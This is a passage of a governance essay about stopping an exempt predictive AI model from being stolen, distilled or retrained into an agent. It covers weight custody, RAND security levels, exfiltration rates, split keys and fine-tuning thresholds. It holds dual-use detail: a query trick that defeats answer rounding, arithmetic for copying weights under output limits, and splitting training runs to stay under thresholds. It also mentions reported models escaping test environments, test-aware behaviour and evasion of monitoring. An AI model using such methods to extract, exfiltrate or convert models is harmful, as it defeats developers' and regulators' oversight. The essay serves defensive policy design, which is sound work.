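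Rounding the Predictor's answers may not stop the builder. A student trained on many rounded scores averages out much of the error. A builder can also recover a particular number by adding a lottery to the question. Suppose the Predictor gives an action a 31% chance of reaching the goal, and the provider rounds to the nearest 10%, so the builder sees 30%. The builder then asks for the probability that the action reaches the goal *or* that a ticket drawn fairly from 1,000, numbered 1 to 1,000, is no higher than *k*, and raises *k* until the rounded answer changes. If the Predictor is consistent, the answer changes to 40% when *k* reaches 58, because the combined probability is then 35%. Solving 0.35 = *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.058 gives the original probability, *p* = 0.31.

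The builder can find the right *k* in about ten queries by repeatedly halving the range. The same method works if the provider withholds the number and reveals only whether a statement is more likely true than false. Honest customers could use it too, so with rounding, everyone would need about ten times as many queries to get a precise answer. If the provider blocked questions that mention lotteries, the builder could use any other event with a known probability.

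The September advisory recommends that providers secretly give suspected distillers subtly worse answers, since a distiller who knew could switch to another account. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers and have no way to know. This would be especially harmful with a Predictor, because a programmer can test bad code, but a patient's death after a forecast of a 0.1% risk of death doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

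Secretly altering the Predictor's estimates would also take the system outside its safety argument, because the theorem by Bengio and colleagues covers only a system that either releases the Predictor's estimate or returns "no prediction". A provider that suspects distillation should therefore refuse to answer, even though refusing warns the distiller.

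## Keeping the weights in custody

Retraining the Predictor requires a copy of its weights, although training another model as an agent on the Predictor's answers does not. The developer can make a copy harder to get by keeping a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where every copy of the weights is and who has had access to it. A regulator can also use this record to identify which files the exemption still covers.

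### The custody procedure

Custody starts with a list of every copy of the weights, including checkpoints saved during training, compressed versions that need less computing power, backups, and copies sent to the cloud companies that host the model. Checkpoints matter because one saved shortly before the end of training would be nearly as good a starting point for an agent as the finished model.

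This step fails when a copy exists that isn't on the list. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) includes extra, less secure copies among 38 ways an attacker could reach a model's weights. For a moderate level of security, its guidance allows untracked copies inside the company's network if the company regularly searches for them. An exemption needs RAND's stricter rule for higher levels, under which the weights stay in a few central locations and employees can't make their own copies. Some laboratories may be far from meeting that rule. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

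The developer then records a hash of each copy. A compressed version has a different hash from the original, so the developer must also list the file it came from and the program that compressed it. An inspector can rerun that program and check that the result matches. A file whose hash isn't on the list may be a converted model or the result of a clerical mistake, and the exemption shouldn't cover it until the developer shows which. The developer must also record hashes of the programs that load the weights, because an adapter can change the model's behaviour without changing the original file.

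Each time a copy moves, a log should record who moved it, when, where it went, and its hash before and after. The log will then show whether a copy left one data centre and never reached the next, unless an administrator can delete entries. RAND therefore recommends storage that accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions, and at higher security levels a one-way link that sends the log to separate hardware. It also recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each deliberate copy.

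Requiring two people for access protects against one dishonest or deceived employee. It fails if an attacker controls both employees' computers, or if an engineer can avoid the approval system by opening the files directly. One of RAND's remedies is to delay any change to the code that handles the weights by at least 24 hours, so that an attacker can't propose and approve a change overnight. RAND would also let no more than 20 people copy the weights. Some of the experts it interviewed thought weights couldn't be secure unless very few people had access, while others thought such limits unnecessary or impractical.

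Encryption protects a stolen file only if the thief can't also get the key. Ordinary encryption also leaves the weights exposed while the model runs, because a chip can't calculate with encrypted weights. Confidential computing addresses this by decrypting the weights only inside a sealed part of the hardware, which runs only code that someone has approved and signed in advance. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was important, although in 2024 the versions available for AI chips didn't protect against physical attacks. Even inside the sealed hardware, someone can convert an exempt Predictor into an agent if the approved code includes a training program.

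Deletion is the hardest step to confirm. An inspector can watch a technician destroy a disk, but can't see whether anyone copied it a month earlier. Encryption helps, because if the developer encrypted every copy with the same key, destroying that key makes them all unreadable, including forgotten backups. This fails if someone kept a spare key or an unencrypted copy, so a confirmation of deletion is only as reliable as the earlier list of copies and log of transfers.

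### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers each level should stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption and a log of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; all sensitive actions logged |
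| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and company insiders | Few central copies; access only through restricted software |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network or in specialised tamper-proof devices |

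The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every kind of attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Two companies could therefore interpret "SL4" differently, so a regulator that wants SL4 protection for a Predictor should write the required measures into the exemption.

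The leading companies' public statements in 2026 mostly concern protection below SL5. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, Google raised its standard for models with dangerous potential for misuse to "Security Level 2+". This level is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, roughly the attackers covered by SL3. But Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company accept a different level of security that it judges adequate, for example because it matches the protection of similar models elsewhere. The outside review criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

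Anthropic's policy now requires protection against insiders, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company also recommends that the whole industry aim for SL4 and protect weights against insiders, including the chief executive. This recommendation doesn't show that Anthropic has reached SL4.

AI may also make the same attackers more dangerous. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, identifies AI's growing ability to hack as the main reason for changes throughout that report, including in its appendix on weight security. A criminal gang with a strong hacking model might be able to do what only a state could do in 2024, and a regulator would then need to require stronger security against it.

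RAND judged that no developer could reach SL5 in 2024. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls intended to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and staff, because these take years to prepare. Until SL5 facilities exist, a regulator should assume that a major state could steal an exempt Predictor if it made the theft a top priority.

### How long it takes to copy a model

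A limit on outgoing data can slow a theft enough for someone to notice it. The copying time is:

time = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ bits per second

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it at one gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table compares this with slower connections and with a version compressed to half a byte per weight.

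| Limit on outgoing data | One byte per weight | Half a byte per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 143 years |

The lowest limit is an example from RAND for a server on which researchers can run any code. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs only half a byte per weight, since models compressed that far still work fairly well. Even a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might be dangerous, so RAND suggests treating the model as at least ten times smaller than its file. At SL4, for example, hardware would limit all outgoing data to about 5% of the model's size per year. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years to send out, but a tenth of it would take only two.

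The limit also has to suit the size of the model. The Predictor in the earlier cost estimate has 100 billion weights, which would take up 50 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte per weight. At one megabit per second, a thief could copy it in less than five days. RAND's SL5 measures allow up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network, which is enough for the entire compressed Predictor. Several people would have to approve anything that left, but the limit itself would give no protection. RAND had models of a terabyte or more in mind, and warns that limits of this kind may stop working if small models become dangerous.

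The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about whether a company could limit outgoing data without harming legitimate use. A chatbot that sends 200 bytes of text per second to each of 1,000 users sends out 6.3 terabytes a year, about six times the size of a one-terabyte model. But a Predictor's answer is a single number. If each number is four bytes and the Predictor gives 100 answers a second, it sends out about 12.6 gigabytes a year, or 1.3% of a one-terabyte model. A developer could therefore run a Predictor at this rate and stay under the 5% limit, provided that it didn't also send out the Explainer's text.

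A limit on the network doesn't stop someone from removing a disk, and a terabyte fits on a drive small enough to hide in a pocket. RAND's higher levels therefore ban personal devices near the weights, and SL5 requires that nobody work on the system alone. An attacker could also stay below the limit and copy the model slowly. RAND suggests that approved researchers might each have a quota of one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one researcher would need about 42 years to copy a trillion weights at half a byte each, but 50 researchers could do it together in ten months. A security team therefore has to look for small transfers that add up, and for connections that the limit doesn't cover.

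### Leaks, thefts and misuse

The two best-known leaks both began with people who had received the weights legitimately. In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a download link on a public forum. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model. Secure servers at Meta or Mistral would not have prevented either leak. Because of cases like these, the list of copies must include compressed versions and any copies held by other organisations.

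No confirmed theft of a leading company's weights in 2025 or 2026 appears to have become public. This is only weak evidence that none happened, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew about had never become public.

News reports can make other incidents sound like thefts of weights. *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026) is about leaked documents that described a model. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies, which they could do without copying any weights.

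People can misuse a hosted model without stealing its weights, as happened at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets a program query a hosted model. They used it for work outside their assignments, including on Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The flaw remained open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights.

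Anthropic could end the contractors' access because the model was still running on machines Anthropic controlled. If the contractors had been building an agent, they could have kept the answers they had already collected but not asked for more. A thief with the weights can keep querying the model, remove its guardrail and train it further without the developer's knowledge. A regulator should therefore treat theft of the weights differently from misuse of a hosted model. The developer can respond to misuse by cancelling the keys and searching its logs for signs of distillation, but after a theft the regulator has to assume from then on that someone could convert the model into an agent.

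### Why a leak is permanent and publication ends custody

A developer that discovers a leak can ask websites to remove the file, but it can't find the copies that people have saved privately. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that anyone who has a copy of published weights can copy and redistribute them indefinitely. The recorded hash identifies an exact copy that turns up online, but not a copy in which a thief has changed even a single weight.

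A leaked copy can also become more dangerous over time, since converting it into an agent will probably get cheaper every year. A regulator judging a leak should therefore consider what people will be able to do with the file later, as well as what they can do now.

Publishing the weights has the same effect as a leak, except that the developer chooses it. Guarding particular copies becomes pointless, and nobody can know who has access. The developer can make the weights harder to retrain before publishing them, but can't monitor what people do with them afterwards. Licence terms don't solve the problem either. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

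Developers still have good reasons to publish weights. Researchers can examine a published Predictor without asking its developer, and companies can run it on private data. If equally capable weights are already public, keeping another model's weights secret gives little protection. Google's framework similarly allows open release when the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

A company's estimate of the risks might assume that the Predictor will remain a predictor. For an exempt model, the regulator should compare the benefits with the danger of the agents that people could build from it. It should also require separate permission to publish the model, so that an exemption for running a Predictor doesn't also cover giving it to everyone. The developer could still let outside researchers use the model on its own machines, which would keep the weights in custody and allow much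 of the same research.

Custody may be needed only for a limited time. Open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, according to a 2024 estimate from the research group Epoch AI that Özcan and colleagues cite. Once open models contain as much knowledge as the exempt Predictor, a builder has little reason to steal it. This assumes that developers keep publishing stronger models, which a strict ban on agents might prevent.

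### When the holder wants to convert the model

The procedure so far depends on the developer wanting to keep the model exempt. A developer that wants an agent already has the keys and the machines, and it employs both people who must give approval.

RAND's levels don't prevent this, because they concern theft. Its SL3 measures let trusted researchers fine-tune a model without being able to read its weights, and the tamper-proof devices it proposes for SL5 also support fine-tuning. A company could therefore meet SL5 while turning its Predictor into an agent. Incident-reporting rules can have the same gap. Under a policy proposal Anthropic published in June 2026, critical safety incidents would include theft of the weights and "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of them. Retraining ordered by the chief executive would presumably count as authorised.

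A government may also be able to force a developer to hand over or convert the model. RAND's list of attacks includes pressure through investors, access approved by the company's leaders, and military takeover. One of its SL4 measures gives employees a way to report suspicious access to someone outside the company, such as the FBI if a senior executive is involved. That would help against a dishonest executive, but not if the government had ordered the conversion. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets.

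A regulator could instead place the weights with an independent custodian, which would run the Predictor on its own machines. The developer would send the custodian questions like any other customer, and could convert the model into an agent only with the custodian's help. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities that might suit this purpose. They run fixed software, have few outside connections, and use links whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. A Predictor that rarely changes would fit these restrictions better than a product that its developer updates every week.

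The custodian must take over the weights before the developer can make a secret copy. That means either training the model in the custodian's building or having inspectors watch the end of the training run. The custodian would become an attractive target for thieves, and the government of the country where it keeps its machines could seize them.

Splitting the encryption key prevents any one organisation from having complete control. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. The developer, the regulator and an independent institute each receive one other point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and find the key, but a line through only one of the points could cross the axis at any height. Real systems do the same calculation with whole numbers that wrap around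 at a large prime, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key. To require three points instead of two, the designer replaces the line with a parabola.

The decryption key can be split among the developer and two other parties so that any two of them can recover it. The developer then cannot unlock the weights alone, and the key can still be recovered if one party loses its share. Putting the shares in different countries makes it harder for one government to seize two of them. But a split key protects the weights only while they are encrypted. Once two parties have unlocked the model to answer questions, anyone who controls the machine could copy the weights. Split keys therefore need to be combined with confidential computing, on hardware that runs only the approved prediction program.

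Inspectors who work at the data centre can notice things that encryption can't prevent, such as a missing disk or a new group of chips. They can also check the custody records against the machines in the room. But they can only report what they find, and someone else has to act on it. A later RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries lists enforcement and verification as separate requirements.

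There may be little time to act. The cheapest conversion in the earlier estimate took about $750 worth of computing, or 375 chip-hours, which twenty chips could supply in less than 19 hours. A government that expelled the inspectors in the morning could have a simple agent the next day. An agent near the frontier would need at least $1 million worth of computing, or 500,000 chip-hours, but 10,000 chips could supply that in about two days if the builder had everything else ready.

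A regulator could gain time by combining the three arrangements. The custodian would run the machines, the inspectors would watch them, and the hardware would need a new approval every day from the parties holding shares of the key. If the inspectors were expelled, the other parties could refuse the next approval and the model would stop. A government with physical control of the building might still break into the hardware and extract the weights, but it would first have to defeat the hardware's protections against tampering.

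A government that can't get the weights might still learn how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that the ideas behind a model are spread across documents, code and people's memories, and that some could be conveyed in a short conversation. The computing needed to train the 100-billion-weight Predictor in the earlier example would cost only about $10 million. A state with the method and the data could train its own Predictor of that size and convert it into an agent without access to the exempt one.

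## Limiting who may train the model further

Most people who can retrain an exempt Predictor will have legitimate access to it. The developer has the weights, and a hospital or weather service may have good reason to want a version trained on its own records. The regulator needs a rule about which further training ends the exemption, and a way to enforce that rule on people who already have access.

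### Which changes should end the exemption

The simplest rule is that any change to the weights ends the exemption. An inspector can check for changes with a hash and doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions. The rule also fits the safety theorem, which doesn't cover any later training. But it would end the exemption of a copy stored at lower precision, or of a Predictor trained on another year of weather measurements. A developer that found an error in its data might leave it there to avoid applying for a new exemption. The rule is also too narrow, because someone could add an adapter, train the Explainer further, or train a separate agent on the Predictor's answers without changing the exempt file. The exemption should therefore list every trained part and program that the system loads, and set a separate condition on how people use the answers.

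A threshold on computing power would let people make small changes without asking permission, but a dangerous change can take about as much computation as a useful one. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes the 100-billion-weight Predictor from the earlier estimate on 200,000 patient records of 2,000 tokens each, going through them three times. By the six-operation formula, this takes 7.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training the same Predictor to imitate published records of an agent's work takes 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so any threshold high enough to allow the hospital's training would also allow this.

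Banning certain training objectives addresses the reason for the exemption more directly. The regulator could require all later training to be consequence-invariant, like the original training. But a model can also become an agent by training on records of an expert's actions, which uses the ordinary prediction objective, so the ban would also have to cover the choice of data.

It is harder to decide whether to allow rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems, which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. The correct answer to a problem stays the same whatever the model does, so this training arguably satisfies a rule against rewarding effects in the world. But it still teaches a model to work through many steps toward a result, which an agent also has to do. A ban on all reinforcement learning would prevent this, but it might also forbid part of Scientist AI, whose designers allow a component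 to learn which tools to use based on whether its choices improve prediction.

The regulator could instead end the exemption when tests show that the model has become better at acting. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. An exempt Predictor would already be an agent by the time it failed the test. The gain might also be small, as it was when Zhai and colleagues rewarded their search agent for success.

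A workable rule could combine these. A changed file would lose the exemption by default, but unchanged copies would keep it. The regulator would list in advance the changes a developer may make after giving notice, such as compression with a named program, or more predictive training on a declared dataset with the original objective. Similarly, under the MIRI draft, the treaty's technical body approves a set of small modifications before a monitored training run starts. Any other change would need a new application. The regulator could decide how closely to examine a change based on the amount of computing it used, and could suspend the exemption after a surprising result on a test of agent skills, even if the paperwork was in order.

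### How the MIRI draft treats later training

Article IV of the draft treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. A developer must report a run above 10²² FLOP before it starts and provide the training code, access to all the data and an estimate of the compute the run will use. Developers don't have to report runs below that threshold. For a reported run, inspectors representing the United States and China must then give written approval at the training facility. The run may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can ask for checkpoints or order a pause.

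Under the draft's definitions, post-training between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP needs a report and approval, like any other training run of that size. A "training run" includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and post-training is a training run that takes place after pre-training. MIRI's own summary could give the impression that people need no permission, because it states that they may post-train older models up to the 10²³ limit.

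The lower threshold for banned post-training is aimed at models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Many would have public weights, so a treaty couldn't stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues thought it could prevent large modifications. As worded, the ban also covers later training of a Predictor that received an exemption after the treaty took effect.

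The draft lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100 chips outside declared, monitored facilities. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, 73 days to reach 10²³, and a little over seven days to reach 10²². These figures assume that every chip runs at its full rated speed. At the speed DeepSeek reported for its pre-training, the same chips would need about 210 days for 10²³ and 21 days for 10²².

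The limits would therefore hinder someone trying to build an agent near the frontier on unmonitored chips. They would do little to prevent a conversion that needs only a small amount of computing, because the imitation training in the earlier estimate uses less than 5% of the reporting threshold.

Whether reward training needs approval can depend on which computation is counted. The largest reward-training run in the earlier estimate uses 1.5 × 10²² FLOP and would need approval. If the technical body left out the computation used to generate and score the attempts, the total would be 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under the threshold. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's weights, which doesn't settle whether that computation counts. MIRI acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities.

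A builder could also split the training into several runs. Article IV limits each run separately and has no clause that adds successive runs together. For an exempt model, a regulator should count all training since the exemption, including the training of adapters.

It could go further and set the reporting threshold for exempt weights at zero. The draft leaves room for this, because a model as large as the example Predictor would need a special authorisation anyway, and the technical body could attach conditions. This condition could work while the weights stay in custody, but once people have copies at home, nobody can check what they do with a few chips.

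### European and American rules

The European Union's rule on modified models determines who must carry out the duties of a model's provider, not who may train the model further. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

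The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same amount of new data takes more computing with a larger model. The example Predictor took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a modifier could use up to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 4,300 times as much as the conversion that needs the least computing. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. For a model without systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, about a sixtieth of the example Predictor's relative limit. It is still more than twice the computing used in the largest reward-training run in the estimate.

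The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. But the guidelines aren't binding, and a regulator could argue that turning a predictor into an agent is a significant change however little computing it takes.

The rule is even less suited to a developer that converts its own model. The guidelines treat everything the original provider does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's life, so the provider's further training never produces a new model. The provider still has to keep its documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing the risks. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's service, the Commission would decide case by case which of them modified it, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

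A Predictor might not count as a general-purpose model at first, because it returns only a number, although the Explainer does write text. The indicative test for that category is more than 10²³ FLOP of training and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. The Commission gives the example of a large weather model that falls outside the category because it lacks this ability, though the Commission would still include an exceptionally general model. A builder could remove this distinction with very little training by replacing the Predictor's last layer so that it could write.

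Another part of the guidelines is a better template for an exemption. A provider whose model exceeds the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can try to persuade the Commission that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify it again when any of the facts behind that decision change substantially. For an exempt Predictor, those facts would include the objective, the data, the weights and the guardrail. A developer might still struggle to get this decision, since the Commission asks for evidence about capabilities and doesn't accept safety measures as grounds.

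California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, included rules for modified models. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that level, the original developer would have kept some responsibility for what others made from its model. Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A Predictor turned into an agent at low cost is a good example of that problem.

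California's later law, SB 53, also starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, but it counts a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, so the developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into several runs. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's internal figures. The report also quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June.

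The table applies these limits to the example Predictor and compares them with its cheapest conversion. The SB 1047 figure would apply only if the original model had been large enough for the bill to cover it.

| Rule | Later training before the rule applies | Multiple of the cheapest conversion |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: approval | 10²² FLOP | 22 |
| MIRI draft: ban | 10²³ FLOP | 220 |
| EU guidelines: modifier becomes provider | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4,300 |
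| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 65,000 |
| SB 53 | 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 200,000 |

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier AI largely assume capability comes from larger pre-training runs. For frontier models, later training has since become large enough for the EU's test to matter. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that reinforcement learning now uses more computing than pre-training on balance. One of his examples is Beam, whose developer pre-trained it on 6,144 chips for under four weeks and then ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips for four weeks. An outside company that did the same to someone else's model would probably exceed the EU's one-third threshold, but much of the computing was used to generate attempts, so the answer again depends on whether that computing counts.

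Three proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None was law in early December 2026, when the news site Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That requirement might not cover a predictive model that the developer converted into an agent and kept for its own use. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would have a better chance of noticing such a conversion. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

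### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring how well a model predicts instead of how much computing went into it. Laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. Loss is the average of −log *p* per token, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

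Pachocki argued that perplexity summarises many abilities in one number and remains informative even after models score near the maximum on benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before starting reinforcement learning. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's published losses show the problem when set beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

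| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A lower loss means better prediction, so a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reached a similar conclusion before Kaplan replied. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from GPT-4.5, must have come from later training.

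Laboratories are also hard to compare. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each one measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Kaplan adds that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss.

Kaplan's most important objection for an exemption is that laboratories would respond to limits on pre-training by using smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, Kaplan supports this with automated audits of four Claude models that went through later training together. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better.

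This is weak evidence, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the audit. The comparison suggests that stronger base models behave better after similar training, but it doesn't test the effect of adding more reinforcement learning. Kaplan also concedes that stronger base models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

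A perplexity limit would be a poor test for whether someone has converted an exempt Predictor into an agent. Developers measure perplexity on the pre-trained model, so the number would stay the same however much reward training followed. By itself, the limit would restrict how well a model can predict without preventing anyone from turning it into an agent. A ban on agents that exempts predictors would instead encourage developers to invest in better prediction, and each improvement would make a later conversion more valuable.

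Perplexity could still help a regulator decide which predictors need the strictest conditions. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, and a stronger predictor is a better starting point for an agent. But a regulator would need a new scale for Scientist AI, because its Predictor is trained on differently prepared data to estimate the probability that statements are true.

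Kaplan's alternative combines loss, a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators would work inside the laboratories with access similar to employees'. For an exempt Predictor, they could also look for undeclared training, which cannot be detected from published scores.

### Controlling access to training

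A register of large training runs can help enforce a high computing threshold, but it would never include small conversions. To prevent those, the developer or custodian has to control who can run a training program on the weights.

The most restrictive arrangement is to offer no fine-tuning. Customers send statements and receive probabilities. They can still include their own information in the question, so a hospital could give the Predictor a patient's history and the outcomes of a few similar patients, but not all 200,000 of its records, which come to 400 million tokens. The developer can still retrain the model, so the exemption needs to restrict the developer's training too.

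With hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads data and the host runs the training. The host can offer only the original prediction objective and refuse reward programs from the customer. It can also screen the data, but researchers have shown that screening doesn't reliably prevent harmful fine-tuning. The host should therefore combine screening with other precautions, such as verifying who its customers are, limiting how much each may train, and testing the fine-tuned model for agent skills before anyone uses it.

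The host can make further training safer by training adapters and keeping them on its own machines. The original weights then stay unchanged, and the host can end a customer's access by deleting one small file. A downloaded adapter is harmless while the original weights remain secret, but it would work immediately with a leaked copy of them. Keeping adapters on the host's machines requires specific controls, because adapters are so small that a limit on outgoing data designed for the full weights would hardly delay their transfer.

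Training an adapter on a customer's data might also distort the Predictor's estimates of harm, even by accident, and the guardrail relies on those estimates. The host could avoid this by using the adapter only to answer the customer's question and switching it off for the harm estimates. Estimates from the original weights wouldn't reflect what the adapter had learned from the customer's data, but they would come from the model that the regulator examined.

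Finally, the developer can license selected users to hold the weights. A university could then study the model's internal workings on its own machines. The licence would have to forbid undeclared training and give inspectors access. The university would also need security as good as the developer's, because every extra holder is another place from which the weights could leak, as Meta's and Mistral's models did. Such a licence would not count as open source in the EU, because the Commission requires an open-source licence to let people use, modify and redistribute a model freely. The model would therefore not qualify for the open-source exemption from some of the documentation duties.

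AI companies differ in how much further training they let others do. Moonshot published its Kimi weights, and Cursor and Cognition trained coding agents from them in 2026. The large American companies have kept the weights of their best models private but offered fine-tuning of selected models on their own servers. By 2025, OpenAI's service included reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplied the program that scored the model's answers. That is reasonable for a company whose models are already agents, but offering it for an exempt Predictor would let a customer turn the Predictor into an agent on the developer's own machines.

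### What users and researchers lose

Some users need less than full fine-tuning. Suppose a hospital treats unusually sick patients, and 20% of those to whom the Predictor gives a 10% risk of a complication actually have one. The hospital can correct the answers with a formula:

corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × original log-odds

The hospital chooses *a* and *b* to fit its own past cases. With *b* = 1 and *a* = 0.81, a 10% risk becomes 20% and a 50% risk becomes 69%. This requires no access to the weights, and changing two numbers can't turn a predictor into an agent, but it also can't add knowledge of a new disease or a local treatment to the Predictor. For that, the hospital would have to wait for the developer's next version or use hosted fine-tuning, which means sending patient records to another organisation, something some hospitals couldn't legally do.

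Requiring customers to use the developer's machines also gives the developer power over them. The developer could charge high prices for adaptation or refuse to serve a competitor. An independent custodian would have less reason to do either, and the regulator could require it to treat applicants equally.

Safety researchers can only find out how easily a Predictor becomes an agent by trying to convert one, so a rule without exceptions would prevent the experiment regulators most need. Researchers could start with small Predictors that would make harmless agents, and the regulator could approve experiments on larger ones inside the custodian's facility, with inspectors watching as the converted models are deleted. Small models might not behave like large ones, so experiments on them would leave some doubt about the Predictor that matters most.

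The further the Predictor is ahead of open-weight models, the more inconvenience is justified. If those models are just as knowledgeable, strict limits mostly burden honest users. If the Predictor is far ahead, even one unapproved fine-tuning run could produce an agent that nobody could otherwise have built, so it is reasonable to expect a hospital to wait for approval.

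## Making the weights resist conversion

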